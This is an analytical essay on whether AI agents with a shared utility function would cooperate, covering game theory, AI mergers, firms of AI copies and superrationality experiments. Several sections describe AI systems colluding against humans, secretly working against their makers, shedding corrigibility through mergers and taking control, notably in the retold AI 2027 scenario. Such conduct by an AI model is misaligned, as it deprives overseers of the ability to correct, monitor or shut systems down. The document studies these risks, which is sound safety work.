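# Cooperation through a shared utility function: the proposal in AI safety and its theoretical limits

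## The argument that shared goals bring cooperation

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, some writers have proposed that AI agents would cooperate reliably if they all had the same utility function. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and a utility function is, roughly, that goal written as numbers. The proposal covers copies of one AI working on a common task, a machine that adopts a person's goals, and rival AIs that replace their two goals with a single compromise. The reasoning is that agents come into conflict because they want different things, so agents that want the same thing should have no reason to conflict. Whether this is right depends on what "want the same thing" means and on what agents can achieve once they agree, both of which can be described fairly exactly in game theory.

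### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions. One is that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Another is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that preferred C to A instead might pay to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, ending up back at C with less money.

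As the entry *Utility function* on the forum LessWrong explains, an agent that wants chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream itself, and its utility is only a number that records how strongly it wants the ice cream compared with other things. These numbers can favour anything, so having a utility function does not make an agent a utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act is the one that does most for everyone's welfare.

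The size of an agent's utilities means nothing by itself. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. Offered either vanilla for certain or a coin flip between chocolate and nothing, it takes the vanilla, because 5 is more than the expected 4. If we double every number and add 5, no ice cream becomes 5, vanilla 15 and chocolate 21. The coin flip is now worth 13, so the agent still takes the vanilla. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) relies on the standard result that two utility functions u and v represent the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some positive a and some constant b. Two agents therefore share a utility function when their numbers match after such a rescaling, even if the raw numbers differ.

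Two agents can rank every definite outcome the same way and still disagree about gambles. Most people would choose a certain $1,000,000 over an even chance of $2,000,010 or nothing, because the second million would change their lives less than the first. An agent that cared only about the expected number of dollars would take the gamble, which is worth five dollars more on average. Both the people and the agent prefer more money to less, but their utility functions are not rescaled versions of each other.

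### Games and common payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and the utility each player gets from every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, possibly at random. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This makes the equilibrium stable, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

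Pareto optimality is a test of how good an outcome is for the players. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The test is deliberately weak because it avoids adding up utilities across players. Each player's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the preferences they represent, so adding them up is like adding sums of money in currencies with no known exchange rate. Ten dollars and three pesos are worth more than nine dollars and three pesos, but without an exchange rate we can't tell whether they are worth more than nine dollars and five pesos.

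In a common-payoff game, each combination of actions gives all players the same payoff. Two drivers approaching each other on a road without traffic rules are nearly in such a game, because both do well if they both keep left or both keep right, and both do badly otherwise. Agents with the same utility function over outcomes always play a common-payoff game, once their utilities are expressed on the same scale.

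The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example of what goes wrong without common payoffs. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a medium sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is called defecting. The third and fourth columns below show the payoffs used in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023).

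| First player | Second player | Payoff to first | Payoff to second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better either way, so it is strictly dominant, and the same holds for the second player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, call this the paradox of the game.

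Unselfish players can also face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that players who rationally pursue any goals can end up in one. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to allocate. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. The first also values cleaner streets in Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and the second values cleaner streets in Town 2 at the same rate. If both give to the global cause, each fund counts 40,000 units. If both clean up their own towns, each counts 30,000. If one pays for its own streets while the other pays for the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the other 20,000. The game is a prisoner's dilemma even though neither fund keeps any money for itself.

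If each player in the table instead maximises the sum of the two payoffs, both assign 6 to mutual cooperation, 4 to either mixed outcome and 2 to mutual defection. Cooperation is then strictly dominant, because it yields 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the other defects. In the original payoffs, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating always loses 1 and gains the other player 3, so a player who weighs both payoffs equally will always prefer to cooperate.

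Summing the payoffs does not make cooperation dominant in every prisoner's dilemma. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, then cooperation is strictly dominant under the sum exactly when 2R > T + S > 2P. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives conditions of this form, with ties allowed, in connection with David Gauthier's moral philosophy.) If T rises from 4 to 7 in the table, the sums become 6, 7, 7 and 2. The players now do best when exactly one of them defects, and they have to settle which. If T stays at 4 and P rises from 1 to 2.5, mutual defection is worth 5 to each player. That is less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, but a player who expects the other to defect should also defect, since cooperating alone yields only 4. In both variants, summing removes the conflict of interest but leaves the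 players with a coordination problem.

The sum also depends on the scale of the numbers. If the first player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, its preferences stay the same and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the sums become 33 for mutual cooperation, 40 if the first player defects alone, 4 if the second does, and 11 for mutual defection. Two agents that shared this total as their utility function would cooperate perfectly in having the first exploit the second. A shared function therefore sets how much each original party counts, and the parties' preferences don't determine that weight.

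It would be a mistake, I think most game theorists would agree, to describe any of this as a solution to the prisoner's dilemma.

Giving the players common payoffs replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a different game. As Sourbut and colleagues remark, the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Other routes to cooperation leave the players' goals unchanged. When the same two players meet repeatedly, for example, each can cooperate until the other defects and then always defect. If both care enough about the future, neither gains by defecting first. These players still want different things and cooperate out of self-interest, whereas agents with a shared utility function want the same thing and need no threat of retaliation.

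### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Two or more agents can have the same utility function over outcomes.
2. Agents with the same utility function have no conflict of interest.
3. Agents without a conflict of interest reach the best joint result open to them.
4. Sameness is within reach in practice: by copying an agent, by having one agent learn another's utility function, or by merging two utility functions into one.
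5. The common utility function is one that people have reason to want maximised.

If all five claims are true, a common utility function brings cooperation that people should welcome. But any one of them could be false even if the other four are true.

The claim that agents can have the same utility function is more plausible for machines than for people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that teammates who both want to win a match may each want to score the winning point, whereas developers can more easily give several AI systems the same goal. A person or company that deploys many agents on one task has good reason to do so. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objected that AIs may well have no explicit utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem weakens this objection, because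 it concerns an agent's preferences and does not require a utility function to be written in the agent's code. The objection is stronger for an agent with inconsistent preferences, which has no utility function to share.

Agents that share a utility function have no conflict of interest, almost by definition. If two agents assign the same numbers to the same outcomes, one cannot prefer x to y while the other prefers y to x. People make mistakes when they apply this rule to agents whose goals only sound alike. Hammond and colleagues note that two contestants who "both want the prize" are rivals. Copies of one AI are also rivals if each wants to have the money itself.

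Agents that agree on the best outcome can still fail to reach it. In a common-payoff game, the best outcome is always a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by deviating from it. But there may be other equilibria, and the two drivers can want the same thing and still collide. Hammond and colleagues call such failures miscoordination and distinguish them from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they don't expect the same of conflict, where more capable agents may do more damage. If they are right, a common goal helps even if agents sometimes fail to coordinate, because the remaining failures come from limited competence and should become rarer as the agents improve.

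The practical claim in premise 4 covers three different techniques. The first is copying, which is easy with software. The second is learning another person's or agent's utility function by inferring it from what they do. The third is merging, an idea that goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a mailing-list post that compares AIs with companies and describes a merger as the creation of a third AI. Any of these might produce utility functions that are only nearly the same, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give a game in which a small difference ruins the result.

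The other four premises do not support the last one, that people have reason to want the common function maximised. People sometimes do not want AI agents to cooperate. Pricing programs that shared the goal of high joint profits would cooperate by keeping prices up, at customers' expense. Some safety methods set one AI system against another so that each exposes the other's errors. These methods would stop working if the two systems shared a goal that they could better achieve by hiding those errors.

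### Aligned with each other, aligned with people

Writers on AI safety call an AI aligned with someone when it has the same preferences as that person or tries to do what that person wants. "Alignment" can also mean how closely agents' preferences match. Much of the appeal of a shared utility function comes from failing to distinguish these two senses.

Sourbut and colleagues separate failures of cooperation from failures of control with a model called a delegation game, in which several principals (the people on whose behalf agents act) each hand all decisions to their own agent. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beach road. Each car values the motorway at 6 and the beach road at 2, but loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get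 3 each. They would have averaged 4 if one had taken the beach road, so this is a failure of cooperation between the cars. If a passenger wanted the sea view and the car took the motorway anyway, that is a failure of control, even if there are no other cars on the road.

The model has four measures, one of alignment and one of capability for each kind of failure. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four are independent. Whatever values three of them take, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value from 0 to 1. Two cars could therefore have identical preferences and coordinate perfectly, yet take both passengers somewhere neither wants to go.

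The reverse is equally possible. Each charitable fund could hand its $10,000 to an AI that wanted exactly what the fund wanted, and the two AIs would face the same prisoner's dilemma as before. Sourbut and colleagues construct two-player games in which each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them without error, yet the principals' welfare in the only equilibrium is near the bottom of the possible range.

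Designers also cannot always align agents both with each other and with their principals. If two agents have the same utility function, and each has the same preferences as its principal, then the two principals must have the same preferences. If the principals disagree, a shared utility function must differ from the preferences of at least one of them.

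## Who has made the case, and what critics answered

Most writers who expect AIs to cooperate by sharing a goal have offered this as a forecast, and some find it alarming. Several start from the economics of companies, where getting many people to work toward one goal has long been difficult and expensive.

### Merging instead of trading

Dai's 2008 post begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they save some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue their own interests. The merged company bears these agency costs for as long as it exists.

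Two AIs could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have only the interests its makers gave it, so nobody would need to supervise it afterwards. Each maker would have to check only once, during construction, that it would pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running, presumably because both parties can watch the construction from the start, whereas a finished AI can show others code that it doesn't run.

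Dai concluded that, if this is right, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent in control of everything. Minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves so that each maximises the same combined function, provided that a trustworthy third party checks that they have all done it. That process might stop when only two blocs remain, because no third party would be left to check.

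Dai also saw that the AIs would have to average their probabilities as well as their utility functions, because two agents with the same goals but different beliefs can still choose differently.

The parties to a merger still have to bargain over the weights, and each may gain by exaggerating its strength before the deal. The main advantage of merging is that nobody can go back on the deal later. Suppose the stronger of two AIs would win a war with probability 80%, and the war would destroy much of what they were fighting over. Both would do better to hold a lottery that gives the stronger AI everything with probability 80%. But if the stronger AI lost the lottery, it could start the war anyway, which would raise its total chance of winning to 96%. The weaker AI would foresee this and refuse the lottery. A merger avoids this problem because the two AIs no longer exist separately, so neither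 can start a war.

Merging would be good for the AIs, but it might leave people worse off. One hope for a future with very capable AIs is that they will need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws will protect people's property. AIs that had merged would not need such laws.

Merging could also discourage corrigibility, a safety measure that means an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI can't easily merge with one that isn't, because the successor either keeps the off switch or loses it. If merging brings a large advantage, the corrigible AI becomes less competitive.

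### Firms made of copies

In 2019 Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* reached a similar result without any merging of goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Large companies have several advantages over small ones. For example, they spread fixed costs over more sales, and two monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of each adding a markup. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size.

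According to Dai's post, if every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wants, the company would eliminate "almost all" of its internal coordination costs, meaning those that come from differences in values, such as monitoring employees and auditing their work. The company could then grow much larger than any company today. The workers don't need an explicit utility function for this, as long as they are all loyal to the same person.

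The post also lists "suboptimal Nash equilibria in general" among the problems avoided, which is too broad. A company of loyal copies would have no internal conflict, but it could still miscoordinate and would still have to get information to the workers who need it.

Dai warned that if one AGI can run an economy more efficiently than many firms, some countries may nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. Countries that refused might be unable to compete. The lack of internal conflict that makes the firm efficient would also free rulers from having to win the cooperation of thousands of people, a need that has limited what they can do.

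How much this matters depends partly on how many AIs will be copies of one another, and there is an economic reason to expect many. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent that model than to train their own. Even a rival that trains its own model has reason to imitate a method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive.

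AIs this similar would probably cooperate more easily, which would make wars and failed negotiations between them less likely. But they would also tend to have the same flaws. If one were secretly working against people, the others probably would be too, and they could wait until acting together was likely to succeed. People would then get no early warning from a single AI that acted too soon.

The weak step in this argument is inferring similar goals from similar designs. Developers adapt one model to many jobs by training it further on different data, which may change the resulting systems' goals. Humans have very similar brains and still fail to reach agreements.

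The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the most detailed picture of a company of copies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer according to one plan. There would be no principal-agent problem, in which employees may pursue something other than the company's profit. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. Patel also calls this merging, but his copies share a goal from the start and are pooling knowledge, whereas Dai's two AIs have to compromise between different goals.

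Patel is mostly enthusiastic about how fast such firms could grow and improve, but is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how they will work. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that one firm would take over the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that planning inside a firm needs an outside check, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grew too large might not notice that its market had changed, and might go on planning very efficiently for the old one. I'd add that if all the managers are copies of one mind, none is especially likely to notice what the others have missed.

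The essay concedes in a footnote that the principal-agent problem between the firm and its shareholders would get worse, because the AIs running the firm would know everything about it and the shareholders would know roughly nothing. The conflict of interest between managers and staff would still disappear.

### Whether copies stay one agent

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* (2025), a post on LessWrong, goes further and doubts that advanced AIs will be separate agents at all. It responds to a tweet by Seb Krier, who wrote that people overrate individual intelligence and that most innovations come from cooperation and competition. The post argues that people cooperate through institutions because they can't combine their minds. They need contracts because nobody can directly verify a promise, and prices because information about what others want and can produce is scattered.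 AIs that could copy skills to one another like files and inspect one another's goals would need neither, and the post asks why they "would remain separate enough to need trade".

Part of this argument rests on a confusion between conflict and scarcity. An agent with a single goal still has to decide which task gets the next hour of computing time. Pricing that time may be a good way to decide, even when there is nobody to bargain with.

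Readers of the post instead disputed whether instances of one AI (running copies of the same model) would remain one agent as they did different work. One reader argued that giving instances different contexts (the material each receives for its task) in effect turns them into different specialists. The author replied that AIs can share context much faster and more accurately than people can, at first through summaries and later by exchanging the network's internal representations directly. The author also thought most jobs require little special context, since people become competent at most of them within six months to three years.

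Other readers were less sure that sharing would be so easy. An instance can copy another's context, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If instances learn instead by changing their weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, they may become so different that one can't use what another has learned. The central question was whether important new contexts will multiply as fast as a single model's capacity to absorb them grows, and one reader guessed that they always will.

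Most of this is a dispute about knowledge. Two instances that know different things can still have the same utility function, and then they have no reason to fight. But copying a model doesn't guarantee that the copies share a goal, because the context can supply the goal as well as the information. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the instructions give the two copies opposed aims although their weights are identical. Many current AI agents get their goals this way, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents have trouble when they treat one another as long-lived peers with goals of their own.

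One reader also raised the problem of trust. An AI that receives weights from another must check that the result will still serve its own interests, much as a company must worry about what is hidden in outside software it installs. Copies that already trust one another could skip this check, but an AI that was only pretending to share their goals could exploit that.

### A compromise at people's expense

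*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast with two endings, describes a merger of the kind Dai had in mind, and it ends in disaster. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs both secretly work against the people who made them. Their goals differ, but neither wants to fight the other, and they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

In 2029 the two AIs propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. The two governments believe it will want both countries to flourish and accept the plan under international monitoring, but the AIs have designed it as a compromise between their own goals. The following year Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. The AIs in the story do achieve lasting peace with each other, but that peace leaves people without a rival AI that might have served as a counterweight.

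An appendix explains how two powers could carry out such a replacement without trusting each other, which helps with the difficulty Dai had noticed about the last two blocs. Each side gradually replaces its old AI with the new one, so the successor enforces the agreement. If one side breaks the agreement when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide some data centres, but once the successor runs most of that side's infrastructure, it will use that infrastructure to search for them.

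This mechanism requires being able to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues an agreed aim, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as impossible today. It also protects only those who can tell what the successor will really do, which in the story means the two AIs but not the governments. The scenario shows that the steps fit together, and that an agreement can solve the AIs' problem of trust without solving the people's, but it is not evidence that any of this is likely.

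The appendix mentions that the successor could be bound to obey a treaty rather than combine its makers' goals. Rival AIs could then keep their separate goals and divide resources, for instance by allotting each a fixed share of outer space, while the jointly built AI policed the boundaries. This would be cooperation without a shared utility function. People might prefer it if the treaty gave them a share, since they could use that share according to their own values, whereas under a blended goal they would get only what the weights allowed.

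In the other ending of *AI 2027*, people deliberately make it harder for copies of an AI to cooperate. The staff of the American company find signs that their most advanced AI is working against them, so they lock the memory that its copies share. Half a million copies then have to write to one another in English, and weaker AIs search the messages for lies. The company presumably loses some efficiency, a loss that enthusiasts for automated firms would also have to accept if they couldn't be sure of the copies' goals.

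### Goals that nobody can read

Averaging two utility functions requires finding them first. Today's leading AIs are neural networks whose behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody has written their goals down in a form that another AI could copy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is little help to two AIs trying to merge if neither can find the other's utility function or even its own. They might learn little about each other's goals by reading each other's code.

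Dai had some sympathy with this kind of doubt from the beginning. In the 2008 post, Dai mentions having argued earlier that an intelligence need not be an optimiser, meaning something that pursues one well-defined objective. Dai suggests that an intelligence might first satisfy whatever goals don't fit that description, such as answering certain philosophical questions, and then treat what remained as an optimisation problem. This reply is rather speculative because it assumes that the intelligence would eventually finish with those first goals.

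*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes a firm of copies, which can cooperate without an explicit utility function if they are loyal to one person. Rival AIs could also negotiate a successor's values in ordinary language, somewhat as people negotiate a constitution, and then train the successor on the result. They would lose the precision of a weighted average and would have to worry about how the successor interpreted the text.

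Two AIs may also be able to combine their networks without fully understanding them. If each could isolate the part of its network that scores outcomes, they could train a new network to pursue a weighted average of the scores. But the scores, like any utilities, have no common scale, so a plain average might barely reflect one AI's goals. The AIs could rescale both sets of scores to the same range, but each would then have to trust that the other hadn't altered its scores before the merger. To agree on the weights, they would probably still have to understand much of both networks.

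Competition might solve the problem over time. Even if most AIs had goals that could not be separated from the rest of the network, a few might have goals that could. Those few could merge, gain the benefits of cooperation and drive out the others. They would need to be nearly as capable as their competitors, and it is an open question whether they would be. If the argument works, it is also bad news for people, because simple goals are the easiest to state and combine, and an AI with a simple goal is unlikely to value most of what people care about.

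Some critics doubt that AIs will be vastly better than people at coordination. The usual argument that they will be is that developers can try out many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and will favour the kinds that cooperate well because cooperation is useful. But what benefits a group need not benefit each member. An AI that accepts help from others and gives nothing back may do better than the cooperators, unless they can detect and exclude it.

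Detecting those who break agreements may be harder among AIs than among people. A person has one body and a limited number of places to hide, while a program can copy itself to another computer and return under a new name. AIs may also differ from one another more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Greater intelligence would help an AI check a partner's promises, but it would also help the partner fake them, and these arguments do not show which ability would improve faster.

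Even if the sceptics are right, AIs that cooperated badly with one another might still cooperate well enough to take control from people. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs even though he had to fight a rival Spanish force in the middle of his campaign.

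## What it means for two agents to want the same thing

The forecasts of firms run by copies of one AI assume that the copies want the same thing. This can mean that two agents run the same code, that each wants the same thing for itself, such as to be rich, or that they rank all possible states of the world, and all gambles over them, in the same way. Only agents with the same ranking are certain to be in a common-payoff game. Agents that have the same code or the same self-centred goal can still be rivals.

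### Preferences about oneself

Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), was surprised that intelligent people had tried to base a universal moral law on the desire for happiness merely because everyone has it. If everyone acted on that desire, he argued, the result would be conflict, since each person wants his own happiness and not a common object. He compared this to a pledge that Francis I of France was said to have made to the Emperor Charles V when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

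The two kings, Francis and Charles, could both have said "I want Milan", but each preferred the world in which he himself held the city. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. An indexical preference is a preference about oneself, so two agents can hold it in identical form and still want incompatible things.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a programmer writes an agent whose goal is to gain resources, then runs two copies, A and B, in the same environment. The code has a formula like "count the resources that I control". If A controls seven processors and B controls three, the formula gives 7 when A runs it and 3 when B runs it. So A will try to increase A's resources, and B will try to increase B's.

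In symbols, the code contains a function f(w, i), where w is the state of the world and i is the agent running the code. A utility function over outcomes depends on w alone, so A's is f(w, A) and B's is f(w, B). These represent the same preferences only if one is a positive rescaling of the other. If A and B are dividing a fixed number of processors, their preferences are exactly opposed. Copies of an agent that learns from a reward signal can have this problem too. If each comes to care about its own signal, they want different things, because the signals are in different computers.

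Agents can share a utility function without being alike. Two programs from different companies, with no code in common, would share one if each program's only goal were to minimize the expected number of deaths from malaria.

To give copies the same utility function, a designer has to remove the indexicals, for instance by making each copy count the resources that all the copies control together. This is hard because people's instructions to AI agents are full of indexicals. An agent that wants to finish "my task" or please "my user" has an indexical goal. If two copies with different tasks need the same computer, they will compete for it, even though neither is selfish in the ordinary sense.

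### Copies that serve different people

At least one AI company has planned for copies that bargain on opposite sides, like the buyer's and seller's agents mentioned earlier. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, including when Claude negotiates for one person against another agent, possibly another instance of Claude, acting for someone else. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party but not to represent that party's interests.

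Anthropic tried this with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once bargaining began. In the version of the market that counted, all the agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth slightly over $4,000. In one negotiation between two copies of Opus, the seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another version of the market, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

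The two copies of Opus had a good deal of common interest, since both preferred a sale at $65 to no sale, but they disagreed about the price. An agent that cared equally about both people's money would have been indifferent between selling at $38 and at $65, whereas the seller presumably preferred $65.

Cases like this are a problem for the view that AIs built alike will cooperate very easily. Critics object that even identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical preferences. Defenders concede that AIs will have such preferences, at least to the extent that they serve people who have them. But they think the most dangerous bargaining would be between AIs that serve people and AIs that work against people, and that these two kinds will not coexist if all AIs are alike. Groups of people with loyal AIs would still bargain with each other, but the defenders expect this to be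 much less risky.

This reply no longer claims that copies will cooperate, only that one kind of opponent will be missing. Groups of people with loyal and very capable AIs could still fight one another, as countries with nuclear weapons can. And AIs that all worked against people would not necessarily share a goal, since each might want power for itself.

### Expecting a copy to decide the same way

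Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate, because each can expect the other to decide as it does. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called this reasoning superrationality. If reason alone settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, all perfectly rational players will make the same choice, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. A rational player can therefore ignore the outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Of the two remaining outcomes, each player does better if both cooperate than if both defect.

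The argument requires every player to be rational, to believe the others are rational, to believe that the others believe this too, and so on. It doesn't require any player to care about the others.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each sent in one choice, to cooperate or defect, which counted against all nineteen others. Each pair of players got $3 apiece if both cooperated and $1 apiece if both defected, while a lone defector got $5 and left the cooperator with nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

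David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) holds that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike. Your choice doesn't affect whether the other player cooperates, and you get more by defecting either way. Causal decision theory agrees, because it tells an agent to consider only what its action would cause. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that it takes that action. If the other player is your copy, your cooperating is strong evidence that it cooperates too, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

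Defenders of cooperation can reply that if a perfect double is certain to do whatever you do, this is as useful to you as causing it. Causal theorists answer that you still don't control your partner's choice, and that you would have got more by defecting. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that few people ever face a near-copy of themselves, but software agents may do so routinely, because different users can deploy copies of the same agent.

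A shared utility function can make this dispute irrelevant. For example, when both players maximise the sum of the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, both theories recommend cooperation.

In another of Hofstadter's games, superrational players still have conflicting interests. Twenty people may each apply for a billion dollars, but nobody gets the money unless exactly one person applies, and the winner may not share it. If all twenty reason alike, their best strategy is for each to apply with probability 1/20, by rolling a twenty-sided die. Someone then has about a 38% chance of winning. But a player who loses the roll cannot win by following the die, and will be tempted to apply anyway. Hofstadter answered that anyone who would give in never really decided to follow the die.

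Players who did not care who won would not have this temptation. If the other nineteen follow their dice, the chance that none of them applies equals the chance that exactly one does. A player who ignored a bad roll and applied anyway would therefore be as likely to spoil someone else's win as to win a prize that would otherwise go unclaimed.

### How alike the agents must be

Superrationality does not require the players to be perfect copies of each other. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains a thousand dollars, and a player who cooperates gives the partner a million. Let r be the ratio of the smaller benefit to the larger. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation if the probability that the partner makes the same choice, averaged over the player's two options, is above (1 + r)/2. The threshold here is 0.5005, only slightly above chance.

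The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table given earlier, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. If two copies receive such different instructions and training that they make the same choice only 60% of the time, they should defect under both theories.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the dispute between the theories by taking the principals' point of view. Each principal submits a policy, a rule by which its agent will act. Before acting, each agent observes a single number that indicates how different the two policies are. A principal who changes its policy also changes this number, which causes the other agent to behave differently, so even a causal decision theorist has to take that effect into account.

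Their main example uses the same payoffs as the table. Each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the observed difference is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and get 3 each.

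Suppose one principal tries to exploit the other by lowering its threshold to 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.1 between the two thresholds. Its own agent then cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time, which raises the principal's average payoff by 0.2. But the other agent also responds to the gap and defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first principal's average payoff by 0.3. The net effect is a drop to 2.9, so two selfish principals can both keep their thresholds at 1.

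This arrangement is more robust than a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself and so defects against one that differs by a single character. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and some ways of measuring difference also allow equilibria in which one player cooperates more than the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in a class of symmetric games that includes this one, provided that the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and meets one technical condition.

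Agents also have trouble learning to cooperate in this way. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each and full defection −5. Networks that only took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. When each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage, but less once each began to train for its own benefit.

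Language models behave differently again. In experiments for the benchmark *CoopEval*, recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas when nothing encouraged them to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then less as similarity rose further, until it never cooperated.

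The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. Maximising its own payoff was an important consideration for every model, and the models rarely mentioned both players' total welfare. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as Lewis did, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control.

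Cooperation of this kind also becomes harder to sustain as the number of agents grows. Kundu and colleagues model similarity as the probability b that another player would make the same change of strategy as you. For a symmetric game with n players, they prove that each player's payoff in an equilibrium based on this reasoning is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below their payoff in the best outcome where everyone acts alike. Here R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b = 0.95, this bound is 5% of R for two players but 62% for twenty, which is a weak guarantee. The models in the experiments also cooperated less when a game had more than two players.

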